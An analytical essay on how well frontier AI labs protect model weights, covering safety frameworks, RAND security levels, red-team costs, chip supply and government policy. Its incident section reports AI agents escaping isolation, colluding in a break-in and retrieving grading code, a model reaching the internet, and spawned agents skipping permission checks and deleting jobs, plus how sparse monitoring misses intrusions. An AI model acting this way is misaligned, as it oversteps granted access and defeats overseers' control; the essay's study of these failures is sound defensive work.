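Frontier labs publish safety frameworks describing the safeguards they intend to apply once their models reach certain capabilities. Before the 2026 revisions, AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks AI companies' safety practices, compared the security plans of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It concluded that the three companies aimed for only SL3 or SL4, even for very powerful AI. The table adds Anthropic's latest policy and the 2025 frameworks of Meta and xAI.

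| Lab | Attackers it means to stop | When it calls for more security | Main exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Most attackers other than states | Roughly SL4 for models that automate AI research or help develop new biological weapons, as advice to the whole industry | States that target it, and insiders who can get access to systems that process the weights |
| OpenAI (2025) | Not specified | Before deployment at "High" capability, and during development at "Critical" | May adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model without them |
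| Google DeepMind (2025) | Those matching RAND's SL2 to SL4, depending on the model | About SL4 once people are mostly out of the AI research loop | Its adoption may depend on whether other labs do the same |
| Meta (2025) | Not specified | At "critical" risk, when it would stop development and restrict access to a few experts | Only what is technically feasible and commercially practicable |
| xAI (2025) | A motivated attacker other than a state | No higher level specified | States |

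Google is unusually open about how security measures can slow innovation, so its framework stops at level 3 for models that only speed up AI research. It wants the whole field to adopt level 4 for models that automate that research, so Google could stay at a lower level without breaking its commitment as long as one serious rival also stayed below level 4.

OpenAI's commitments are harder to test because they don't specify which attackers its security should withstand. AI Lab Watch thought OpenAI's "High" standard sounded like SL2 or slightly better. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a second framework to show how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* lists encrypted weights, approval by several people, and alignment with ISO 27001 and SOC 2, two common corporate security audits. Such audits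 show that a company manages security in an orderly way, but they don't test whether it could stop an intelligence service.

OpenAI still bases its handling of the most serious risks on the older Preparedness Framework. In August, the company said it was preparing another version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026).

Fines for breaking a published safety framework are small for a large AI developer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it's still unclear what counts as a violation. Based on Epoch AI's figures, owning and running a one-gigawatt data centre for an hour costs about the same. A vague framework is harder to violate than a precise one, so the law may discourage labs from naming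 the attackers they mean to stop.

### How Anthropic's promise changed

Anthropic has published the most detail, so its changes are the easiest to follow. Its first policy, in 2023, committed it to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In May 2025, the month it activated its ASL-3 protections, Anthropic widened the list of attackers they don't have to stop. The exemption had covered only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and the new wording extended it to all sophisticated insiders (Anthropic, 2026).

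The word "sophisticated" is misleading, because Anthropic's definition covers anyone who has lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. Most insiders who could steal the weights would meet that definition, however little they knew about espionage. AI Lab Watch adds that many outsiders can hack an insider, so a lab vulnerable to its insiders is also vulnerable to those outsiders. Anthropic requires a second employee to approve access, which weakens this objection but doesn't remove it.

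In the policy, Anthropic had also promised a future standard for protecting weights from states. It rewrote the policy in February 2026, separating its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, includes security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" only among the recommendations. For models that automate AI research, Anthropic itself plans to finish ambitious security research projects, keep complete records of AI development and have AI search those records for threats. It also promises an outside review of its risk reports.

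Anthropic argues that a lab that paused alone would let less careful rivals set the pace. But it promises to delay if it clearly leads the field with a model that can automate AI research and it can't yet show that the risk of catastrophe is contained. Under its recommendations, labs that joined a credible industry-wide safety regime wouldn't have to treat one another as threats to their weights.

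Timing is a more immediate problem. Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, but its target for hardening its internal systems is 1 July 2027. It expects to meet most of its goals before such models arrive, but the hardening may not be one of them. Anthropic also postponed the first phase of its trial of air-gapped work from May to September 2026 so that staff could focus on the hardening. The trial's prototype largely leaves out the physical security that a real site would need.

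### Where the labs actually stand

Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, gave one of the few public estimates of labs' actual security levels in *Security*, a conference talk in May 2025. She thought most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, while a few advanced ones might have begun some SL4 work and some were still much lower (Thiergart, 2025). Her estimate, now 18 months old, is based on her dealings with the companies, and she pointed out that none of this is publicly stated.

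SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, scored 12 frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. These scores cover written commitments to manage all kinds of catastrophic risk, so a lab with strong security but a framework short on detail would score badly. Seven of the 12 frameworks got 0% for involving internal auditors. This may be the most relevant result here, because without auditors a lab's managers may not know whether staff follow the rules.

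Anthropic's August 2026 risk report gives a more recent upper limit on lab security. According to a summary by ai.rud.is, the company says that neither it nor any other frontier developer can yet stop states that use new chains of previously unknown vulnerabilities. In the commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi objects that ASL-3 precautions are no longer enough for Anthropic's current models.

ASL-3 also differs from RAND's SL3, despite the similar name. SL3 requires protection against an employee with real access, a threat Anthropic excludes from ASL-3. On the other hand, Anthropic limits outbound data, which RAND doesn't require in hardware until SL4. Thieves look for the weakest point, so the missing protection against insiders probably matters more than the outbound limits in judging Anthropic's level.

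Anthropic has improved its security since Thiergart's estimate. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide effort that began in April. The company reduced the number of people and programs with permanent access to systems holding weights or customer data. It also set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default and retired old infrastructure. These are mostly SL2 and SL3 measures, which suggests that one of the most transparent labs still had basic work to do in spring 2026.

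The effort also gives a rare indication of cost. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and most teams had finished by early summer. At the $300,000 per person-year assumed earlier, three months of their time would have cost about $11 million. Anthropic also paused most new product features, which may have cost it more than the salaries.

Staying at the same level of security will take further spending. Anthropic expects its attack surface to grow as it adds computers from providers whose security varies, and it expects attackers to improve faster than defences. Stealing the weights also becomes more attractive as Anthropic closes the legitimate ways to use its models without safeguards.

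### Leaks and break-ins on the public record

In both of the leaks that Nevo and colleagues count, from Meta in 2023 and Mistral in early 2024, the company had already let the weights leave its own systems, so no break-in was needed. Meta had sent its model to approved researchers, and somebody posted it online. Mistral said that an employee of an early customer had leaked its model.

The International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment backed by about 30 governments, found no confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights as of December 2025. That still seems true a year later. But the lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that no theft has happened, because copying a file leaves the original in place and a state that stole weights would have strong reason to keep its use of them secret. The incidents of 2026 are more informative because they show what intruders could reach and how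 the labs found out.

In April, an outside tip led Anthropic to contractors at data-labelling companies who had exploited a flaw to get an access key for its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that this access was available for several weeks and included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, for about two of them. Anthropic cut off the access on the day it learned of it, and nobody took weights or customer data.

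In the autumn, the security start-up Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed that the intruders had seen some customers' contact and account details, but not model weights, source code or conversations, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026). Anthropic also said that Cathedral overstated the risk and broke the rules of its bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

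OpenAI's failures in 2026 came from its own models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the July break-in at Hugging Face and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been exchanging messages and that about 700 joined the attack. Five agents also ran commands on OpenAI's research computers and retrieved private grading code, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026).

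In September, an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to its report *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. In that time, an uncapped connection of 10 gigabits per second could carry about 44 GB, most of the 62.5 GB compressed copy in the earlier example, so an emergency stop also needs a cap on outbound traffic.

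The labs seem worse at detecting incidents than at responding to them. Anthropic learned about the contractors from an outsider, and Hugging Face spotted OpenAI's agents before OpenAI did. In another case, an Anthropic employee whose AI use wasn't monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and Anthropic noticed only when one of them deleted a large number of jobs.

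Some of Anthropic's monitors also covered only a small sample of internal AI traffic, in one category 0.2%. If an intrusion took 100 steps and a monitor sampled each one independently at that rate, it would have an 18% chance of sampling at least one. Anthropic has since extended its monitoring to most internal use of its frontier agents. Other labs may have had similar failures without disclosing them, so a count of published incidents could make the most open lab look the least secure.

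### What a security test buys

A lab can pay for two kinds of security test. In an audit or assessment, outsiders compare its defences with a written standard. They read settings and logs, interview staff, look for forgotten copies of the weights, and check who can actually access them. In a red-team exercise, testers try to reach an agreed target by any permitted method. Only a red team tests whether several small weaknesses can be combined to break in, and whether anyone at the lab notices.

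Anthropic's 2024 plans for ASL-3 included outside red teams that would imitate dishonest employees and compromised software suppliers. The company also planned to test its physical security, sweep rooms for listening devices and plant fake model weights as bait. The fake weights are probably the best value because they cost almost nothing and should cause few false alarms, since hardly anyone has an honest reason to open them. A red team can also try to steal them, which tests whether a large file can be taken out but doesn't put the real weights at risk.

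No commercial team can fully imitate an OC5 attacker. The table shows staff costs for RAND's attacker classes at $300,000 per person-year, with "several months" counted as four months and "several years" as three years.

| Attacker | Staff and time | Salaries | What a hired team would still lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC3 | 10 people for four months | $1 million | Permission to commit crimes such as bribery |
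| OC4 | 100 people for a year | $30 million | Also a state's existing tools and legal cover |
| OC5 | 1,000 people for three years | $900 million | Also decades of secret access and the ability to intercept communications |

A large lab could afford the $30 million for OC4 staff, which is less than 0.4% of the annual cost of a one-gigawatt data centre. But it would struggle to find 100 suitable people, and they would lack an intelligence agency's stock of undisclosed security flaws. They also couldn't legally threaten an employee's family or tap a public cable.

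The lab can make up for much of this by giving the testers what a state would probably obtain. To simulate an insider, it lends them an employee's laptop and account, or asks a volunteer to cooperate as if bribed. To simulate an unknown flaw, it gives them control of a server to start from. It can also install an altered component on a test machine to imitate tampering by a supplier.

SL5 calls for eight independent layers of defence. If the first layer stops a team working from outside, the lab learns nothing about the other seven. With simulated access, testers can start behind each layer in turn, which saves the months they would have spent looking for a way in. These tests don't show how likely a state is to get past the first layer, but a lab facing OC5 should assume that a state can.

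Governments could help close the remaining gap. Thiergart suggests that intelligence agencies red-team the work towards SL4 and SL5. An agency might keep its best methods secret, but even knowing that one route of attack works would help a lab find the weakness.

### What a test costs

Prices for tests of this kind don't seem to be public. Based on the table, ten specialists for four months would cost about $1 million in salaries, so a lab might pay $2 million after the testing company adds overheads and profit. The lab's own staff also have to prepare the test and fix the problems found, and that work may well cost more than the test.

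Narrow tests can be much cheaper. In February and March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. At the same assumed salary, that work cost about $17,000.

AI is also reducing the cost of testing. Anthropic built an automated system to attack the filters that stop its models from helping with biological weapons. In 24 comparisons, the system beat the best human attack 23 times and tied once, according to Anthropic's *Previous goals*. It took one to two days, while human testers had taken weeks or months. Breaking into a network is a different task, but Cathedral's intrusion suggests that network tests are becoming faster too. If so, labs could test after every major change instead of once a year.

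### Why testing should come early

The earlier three-route example gives a rough value for a test that keeps a lab from buying the wrong protection first. Spending $90 million on the supply chain reduced the chance of theft by 3.5 points, while spending $30 million on remote intrusion reduced it by 28. Suppose a $2 million test has a one-in-ten chance of getting the lab to switch from the first purchase to the second. On average, the test would save $6 million and reduce the chance of theft by about 2.5 more points, so it pays for itself even if the lab usually learns nothing new from it.

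This helps explain why the experts surveyed by Gekker and colleagues rated assessment and red-teaming so highly, although some of the survey's authors sell both. The case for them is strongest before a lab commits to a building or a chip order, when the findings can still change the design. But a lab shouldn't pay for an elaborate test before it has done the basics. If it hasn't yet searched for stray copies of the weights, the red team will probably find one in the first week, and the lab will have paid a lot for something its own search could have found.

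Labs also need to agree on what a red-team test includes. Gekker and colleagues call for specifications that match each test to a particular class of attacker. Without them, companies can sell both a week of automated scanning and four months of work with simulated insiders as red-team tests, and outsiders can't tell the results apart.

### When a clean result misleads

A lab that passes a weak test may become overconfident. Suppose it believes there is a 50% chance that a top state has a way to steal its weights, and its testers would find such a route 30% of the time if one existed. If they find nothing, the chance that a route exists falls only to 41%. If simulated access raised the testers' success rate to 80%, finding nothing would lower the chance to 17%. Managers who want good news have a reason to order an easy test, even though the lab would learn far more from passing a hard one.

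Test results also go out of date. Anthropic is adding data centres and agents quickly, so a test from the spring may not apply to its systems by autumn. Testing also creates a risk, because a thief who obtained the testers' report would know exactly how to get in. The lab has to protect that report almost as carefully as the weights, and vet the people who write it.

Testers who depend on a lab for future work may soften their findings. Under Anthropic's rules, outside reviewers of its risk reports can't have a financial interest in the company and shouldn't depend entirely on AI companies for their income. But Anthropic has to use such reviewers only if a model can automate AI research and the public report leaves out important information, or if the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of its oversight bodies, asks for a review. A review that the trust requests can stay private. A separate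 outside review about once a year checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether they worked.

Even an honest lab currently has no good way to prove its security level to outsiders. Publishing the full test results would help attackers, and outsiders would learn very little from "we passed" alone. A lab could instead publish who tested it, what kind of attacker the testers imitated, what access they started with, and how many of the serious problems they found were still unfixed after 90 days. A trusted government body could check the secret details. Labs would then have some reason to believe one another's claims, which matters for any lab whose commitments depend on what its rivals do.

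## Where does investment get stuck?

Investment in SL5 seems to get stuck first on the parts with the longest lead times, which somebody has to order years before the need is obvious. AI chips that resist physical attack by a state could take about four years, and no lab or government seems to have publicly committed to buying them. A lab has too little reason to pay for such chips on its own, because much of the benefit would go to others. It also can't make chip makers and cloud companies cooperate. More money now would help with most of this, but money that arrives in 2028 will be too late for the SL5 Task Force's target of 2028 or 2029.

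### What could still be ready by 2029

The table assumes that each piece of work starts in December 2026. The last column counts back from the end of 2029, using the longest lead time in each row.

| Work | Lead time | Finished if started now | Latest safe start for the end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 | About 1 year | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
| SL4 with private money | 2–3 years | End of 2028 to end of 2029 | End of 2026 |
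| One-gigawatt site | 1–3.6 years | End of 2027 to mid-2030 | Spring 2026 |
| Tamper resistance against states | 18 months–4 years | Mid-2028 to end of 2030 | End of 2025 |
| New security feature in an AI chip | About 4 years | End of 2030 | End of 2025 |
| SL5 as a whole | At least 5 years | End of 2031 or later | End of 2024 |

The chip estimate comes from a single case. According to Jang, Nvidia began researching confidential computing for its AI chips around 2019 and shipped the first chip with the feature in July 2023. A later feature might take less time, but labs would still have to buy new chips to replace their old ones. Construction times come from the sites Epoch AI tracks, and the other estimates come from Gekker and colleagues.

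For the last four rows, the latest safe start date has already passed. A lab that begins now can still meet the target only if the work goes faster than the slowest estimates. Vetting looks easier to finish in time, but a lab that waits until 2028 to look for a government sponsor for clearances could easily miss the 2029 target.

Estimates of the timeline for SL5 as a whole differ. In 2024, RAND suggested about five years, which would mean 2029, while the 2026 estimate by Gekker and colleagues points to 2031. Nevo proposes a national effort lasting two to three years, which would end in 2028 or 2029 if it began now. These estimates may be more consistent than they look, because Nevo's programme would mainly develop the tools for SL5, and labs or the government would still have to install them.

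Starting slow work such as chip design and shielding in parallel helps much more than spending heavily at the end. In 2029, a rich lab could still hire guards, buy encryption devices and pay for red-team tests, but it couldn't buy a chip that nobody had designed, and it would have to close part of a running data centre to add shielding to the walls.

If a lab can't do everything at once, it should probably get the building right first. Labs replace their chips every few years anyway, so a secure chip that arrives in 2030 can go into a building designed in 2027.

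Even 2029 may be too late. The SL5 Task Force thinks that on the default path, AI will probably be able to automate AI research before any lab reaches SL5. Anthropic considers this plausible as soon as early 2027. Labs may therefore have to rely on SL3 and SL4 to protect their most valuable models for several years.

### Chips and clouds that labs don't control

A lab can rewrite its own software, but it usually buys its chips and rents many of its data centres. In November 2025, Anthropic became the first frontier lab with partnerships across Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, according to Jang. It uses Amazon's and Google's chips as well as Nvidia's. OpenAI has made deals with AMD and Broadcom to supplement its Nvidia chips. Having several suppliers gives a lab more computing power and a better bargaining position, but it also gives thieves more places to look for the weights.

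Suppose a lab runs its model in five places. The chance of theft is 1% a year at four of them and 10% at the fifth. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft in a year is about 13.5%.

| What the lab does | Chance of theft in a year |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.5% |
| Halves the risk at the four better places | 11.8% |
| Halves the risk at the worst place | 8.7% |
| Stops using the worst place for this model | 3.9% |

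These numbers are invented, but they show why a lab should start with the weakest site. The cheapest option may be to keep the most sensitive model off that site, which requires no help from the chip maker. Jang warns that this restriction gets harder to maintain as labs add more kinds of hardware. It is also expensive if the weakest site has the only spare computing power.

One customer can sometimes get a chip maker to act. Nvidia began its research on confidential computing because a single customer asked for it, according to a speaker at a workshop Jang attended. But Nvidia could expect to sell the feature widely, because it is useful to banks, hospitals and many other customers. Far fewer customers need a chip that survives physical attack by an intelligence agency.

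Google designs its own AI chips and also develops frontier models. In May 2024, its safety framework listed chips with confidential computing as part of its highest security level. At the October 2025 workshop, a Google representative confirmed that the company's own chips still didn't support confidential computing and told Jang that more demand might lead the company to add it to its plans. Dependence on suppliers therefore can't be the whole explanation.

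Joint orders could solve part of the problem. Suppose a chip feature costs $300 million to develop and is worth $100 million to each of five labs. No lab would pay for it alone, but all five would gain by paying $60 million each. But they would first have to agree on exactly what to order, and they have few common specifications. Jang notes that NIST last updated its guidance on confidential computing in February 2023, five months before the first AI chip with the feature shipped.

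The SL5 Task Force already includes decision-makers from labs and chip companies, so it is a natural place to prepare a joint order. Its plans include joint statements about obstacles, but no joint purchase.

Some defences also have no clear owner, so a lab, a cloud company, a chip maker and a builder might each assume that another is responsible for blocking a particular attack. IAPS counts attacks that exploit these gaps among the areas that most urgently need improvement. It adds that AI data centres still rely on some components made in China, and that outside researchers struggle to study leaked signals from AI chips because the designs are secret. A contract that makes one company responsible for each route of attack would cost little and could prevent some of these gaps.

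### Do labs have enough reason to pay?

Nevo gives two reasons why the market won't produce enough security. The first is that a lab bears only a fraction of the harm from an attack. He gives the example of a foreign state that plants a backdoor in an AI system for use in a future war. The backdoor wouldn't affect the company's profits in peacetime. IAPS adds that a breach can also harm the lab's competitors. Nevo's second reason is that a lab that invests heavily on its own falls behind rivals that don't.

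A calculation with invented figures shows where the first argument matters. Suppose a theft would cost the lab $10 billion and everyone else $90 billion. Reducing the chance of theft by one percentage point is worth $100 million to the lab and $1 billion to society as a whole. The lab should be willing to buy, without public money, any measure that costs less than $100 million per point. The measures in the earlier three-route example cost between $1 million and $26 million per point, so the lab would buy all of them.

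Building a one-gigawatt site to SL5 might add about $3.3 billion to its cost. If that reduced the chance of theft by ten percentage points, each point would cost $330 million, which would be good value for society but a bad deal for the lab.

Labs have strong commercial reasons to protect model weights, which Gekker and colleagues describe as representing billions of dollars in research and development. But how much a lab loses from a theft depends on who steals the weights. A company that sells a stolen model takes customers from the lab, whereas a state that secretly uses one for spying or weapons research may not. Labs therefore probably have the least commercial incentive to defend against the attackers that SL5 is meant to stop.

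The argument about rivals also has some support in Google's and Anthropic's policies, which both depend partly on what rivals do. If SL5 slowed one lab's research by 10% and its rival did not slow down, the first lab would fall about five weeks behind in a year. If both slowed equally, neither would gain on the other.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called on the industry to slow down, and OpenAI joined Anthropic in pledging to do so (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Labs will evidently slow down somewhat despite competition when the danger seems immediate and a rival does the same. But OpenAI's pause in training lasted less than two weeks, while SL5 could slow a lab down for years.

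Neither argument fully explains why some basic measures were still missing in 2026. Anthropic spent part of the spring removing permanent access to sensitive systems, a measure that cost little and mainly protected Anthropic itself. The more likely cause of the delay is that engineers were busy building products. *Securing AI from exfiltration*, multipliercg's recruitment post for an AI security incubator, similarly describes lab security teams as trying to improve security without slowing development. So rivalry may delay even cheap measures by taking up engineers' time.

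Nobody seems to have measured how much labs underinvest. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examined seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. The bodies that set them up believed market forces alone wouldn't produce adequate protection. The concern is therefore common, but these examples don't establish that it is correct for AI labs. Nevo's case seems convincing for the most expensive parts of SL5 and much weaker for SL3, which a lab should want for its own sake.

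### Knowledge that stays inside governments

A lab willing to pay for top-level security may not know what to buy. Few people have worked on attacks by the most capable states or on defences against them, and many of those people work for governments. Gekker and colleagues say that specifications for top-level red-team tests will have to compensate for this shortage of experts. The incubator's recruitment post lists "experience building SL5 environments" as a relevant background, but RAND concluded in 2024 that no lab could yet build such an environment. In practice, labs would have to hire people who have protected military or intelligence systems and teach them how AI companies work.

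Nevo also says that the US government has held back some anti-tamper technology because it is sensitive. Chip makers may therefore spend years reinventing methods that already exist. Nevo suggests that agencies license or release some of the technology, pay to adapt it to ordinary chip design, and set up laboratories to test the results. The government has reason to be careful, because an adversary who learned how a protection works might find a way around it. It could start by testing companies' designs in secret and telling them only which ones failed.

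Warnings about current attacks are often classified too. A lab needs cleared staff to receive the full details, so weak vetting also leaves it with less information about threats. Governments also learn too little from labs. IAPS notes that most AI companies don't have to report security incidents. OpenAI chose not to tell the authorities about a significant breach in 2023 because it thought the attacker was acting alone and had no link to a foreign government, though an intelligence agency would have been better placed to check that.

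A US law that set up voluntary sharing of cyber threat information between companies and the government expired on 30 January 2026. In April, Congress was still considering whether to renew it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Labs can still talk to one another and to agencies, but their lawyers may be more cautious without a law for this purpose.

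The NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, has since launched a Super Intelligence Security Center, which aims to use intelligence in its work with industry, universities and other agencies. The center could be a good way to pass warnings to labs, provided that labs have people who are allowed to read them. Gekker and colleagues also recommend a dedicated channel through which labs can share incidents and near misses. This channel would have to be fast, because they think some vulnerabilities may stop being relevant within months.

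### Buying the option

Nevo and the SL5 Task Force both recommend preparing for SL5 without adopting it yet, and the Task Force wants labs to be able to switch within six months. Suppose this preparation costs $300 million and would bring SL5 forward by three years, and the lab sees a 20% chance that it will need SL5. The preparation is worth buying if those three years of protection would be worth more than $1.5 billion to a lab that turned out to need them. If the lab sees only a 5% chance, they would have to be worth more than $6 billion. These figures are also invented, but the example shows that preparing can be worthwhile before a lab is sure it will need SL5.

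Nevo argues that having the option doesn't in itself slow AI progress. That is mostly right, since a thicker wall doesn't delay an experiment, but engineers can't work on models while they are building and testing security tools. The option also loses value if nobody maintains it, because trained staff leave and an unrehearsed procedure may take far longer than six months to introduce. The lab should try the full arrangement for a few weeks each year, perhaps on one small cluster.

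In late 2026, the option was still mostly at the planning stage. Besides the SL5 Task Force's prototypes, an organisation called Intelligence Security Lab was developing highly secure clusters, according to the recruitment post. These projects may solve many design problems, but labs would still have to decide to change the designs of their next data centres.

### Who would pay, and who would own the sites?

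Nevo wants the White House to lead a programme involving the Pentagon, the Department of Energy, the NSA and other agencies. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would fund new security technology. Pilot sites would come next, followed by the government-owned full-scale sites. The full-scale sites would cost tens of billions of dollars and run much like the Department of Energy's national laboratories. Nevo says each part would be useful without the rest, so a government could start with the cheaper ones.

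The White House has adopted parts of this approach. In a June 2026 memorandum, President Trump told the defence secretary and the head of the NSA to work with companies on preventing the theft of advanced models, and told agencies to help secure the data centres behind those models (Government Executive, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*, 2026). No public budget for SL5 sites seems to have followed. In November, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher were still urging the government to treat lab security as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision (*Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, 2026).

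Government ownership wouldn't automatically make a site safer, because hackers frequently breach even high-security government systems, as IAPS points out. A lab might also fear that the owner of the building would eventually control who could use the model. If several labs shared one site, a foreign state would have a single, extremely valuable target. SL5 also needs steady support for at least five years, which would probably span a change of president. Gekker and colleagues therefore recommend funding over several years, independent audits and rules that stop either side from dominating.

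The government could instead subsidise security at sites that companies own. In the earlier example, a $1 billion measure that reduced the chance of theft by five points would save, on average, $500 million for the lab and $5 billion for society. The government would need to contribute only a little over $500 million to make the investment worthwhile for the lab. But the government doesn't know how much the lab would lose from a theft, and the lab has a reason to understate that loss to get a larger subsidy.

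A subsidy can also pay for something the lab would have bought anyway. This is a serious objection because, according to IAPS, the companies that own AI data centres plan to invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Public money should therefore go to measures that labs can't justify commercially, such as resistance to physical attacks by states, rather than to login keys or ordinary monitoring.

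Gekker and colleagues also suggest purchase guarantees, which seem especially suitable for chips. The government would promise to buy a fixed number of secure devices that passed its tests. The chip maker would still risk failing the tests, but it would no longer risk building a successful device that nobody buys. Taxpayers would pay nothing for devices that failed. The main difficulty would be writing a test as demanding as a real attack by an OC5 attacker, which again requires knowledge that governments keep secret.

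### Rules that would apply to every lab

A shared standard could reduce the fear of falling behind, because every lab would have to accept similar costs. IAPS says that a standard for AI data centres would also help companies prove their security to investors, insurers and customers. Mitch and colleagues draw on case studies, interviews and reading to compare four ways to govern lab security.

| Approach | Expected security | Expected compliance | Burden on industry |
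|---|---|---|---|
| Legally binding standards | High | High | High |
| Approval needed for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by industry | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

These ratings are judgments, but they fit the incentives. A lab that expects SL5 to slow its research can refuse to join a voluntary scheme, so the organisers have to keep the rules mild. Legally binding standards have the best chance of stopping state attackers, but Mitch and colleagues acknowledge that such standards could also limit innovation, keep small companies out and weaken American competitiveness. Applying the strictest rules only to developers of the riskiest models would spare most small companies, but it wouldn't help against a foreign rival that ignored the rules.

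The strongest approach currently has the least political support. In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to Lau and colleagues. Later that month, leading AI executives signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump.

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025), part of the defence act passed that December, goes somewhat further. It requires the NSA to write guidance on protecting AI from theft by hostile states. The agency may share computing resources with companies that cooperate voluntarily, and it may issue the guidance in classified form. Classification would allow more useful detail, but labs without cleared staff couldn't read the classified guidance.

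Section 1513 of the same act could have more effect on what labs buy. It directs the Pentagon to develop security requirements for the AI it acquires and add them to its contracting rules. According to Mondaq's *CMMC for AI*, these will apply to contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the Pentagon. Those contractors could include cloud companies, so the requirements might solve part of the dependence problem.

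But U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) also directs the Pentagon to weigh the costs of security against its benefits, so the requirements may stop well short of SL5. They probably won't cover a lab's most capable research model if the Pentagon doesn't use it, even though that may be the model a state most wants to steal.

An earlier draft of the act would have created a public-private partnership to protect highly capable AI systems, according to GovWin's *Cybersecurity Provisions in the Draft FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. The partnership could have given agencies and labs a permanent forum to agree on joint projects, but it doesn't appear in the Congressional Research Service's list of the provisions that became law.

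More proposals followed in 2026. A bipartisan Senate bill would create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). A House Armed Services Committee proposal for the next defence act included a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities within the Pentagon. The House text of that act, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), also includes a trial of automated tools for managing data security in AI systems. The act was still not law in early December. None of these measures would pay for an SL5 building or a new chip.

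### What philanthropy can fund

Philanthropic funders can move faster than Congress, but they have far less money. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* offers a total of $2 million to $10 million for security features built into AI hardware. Longview wants projects such as secure bandwidth limiters, tamper-resistant enclosures for existing machines, and attempts to break new and existing protections. Its announcement, *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*, names securing weights as one of the aims, but Longview is also interested in export controls and in checking compliance with international agreements, so only part of the money may go to protecting weights.

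At the $300,000 per person-year assumed earlier, $10 million would pay for about 33 person-years. That is enough to design and test several small devices, but the same sum would cover only about ten hours of owning and running a one-gigawatt data centre. A full-scale government programme at $20 billion would cost 2,000 times as much.

Funding may be scarcest between those two amounts. An inference pilot costing around $670 million, or a secure AI chip that might cost hundreds of millions to develop, is too expensive for this kind of grant and hard for one lab to justify. But a small grant could pay for a working enclosure and an independent attempt to break it. Several labs could then use the results to write an exact specification and ask a chip maker for a price.

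## Is the highest level reachable, and is it worth paying for?

SL5 is probably reachable for a few isolated sites, but not for everything a frontier lab does. It is easiest to justify for a model that can automate AI research and is kept for the lab's own use. Critics argue that no defence can stop the most capable states, that rivals can get the same abilities without stealing the weights, and that so much secrecy is itself harmful.

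### Could any lab keep out a top state?

Some AI safety researchers want security that would give even a top state's best effort an 80% to 90% chance of failing over two years. Some security practitioners consider this impossible for a file that has to stay in use. They think RAND's benchmarks leave out many standard espionage techniques, and that even benchmarks covering those techniques wouldn't be enough.

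They also doubt that companies would accept the isolation. In their experience, organisations ask for very high assurance, refuse the measures it requires, and then install something much weaker that they call equivalent. The SL5 draft arguably already makes such a compromise by allowing encrypted links between offices and data centres. Even before the 2026 revisions, AI Lab Watch expected labs to abandon their security plans, and noted that all of the labs' safety policies allowed for this.

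RAND's definition of SL5 requires less than these researchers want. An SL5 system only has to be one that could plausibly stop most OC5 operations. Suppose it has a 60% chance of stopping each one, and states mount three independent operations against the lab in two years. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. For an 80% chance of keeping its weights, the lab would need a 93% chance of stopping each operation. A lab could therefore meet the definition of SL5 and still expect to lose its weights if several states tried hard enough to steal them.

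Imperfect security is still valuable. A defence that holds for a year may protect a model until the model is out of date, and a lab that detects a theft can at least warn the government. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a 2025 essay by a researcher at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, adds that top intelligence agencies don't want terrorists to have dangerous AI either. A model that only those agencies can steal will probably spread more slowly than one that criminal groups can steal too.

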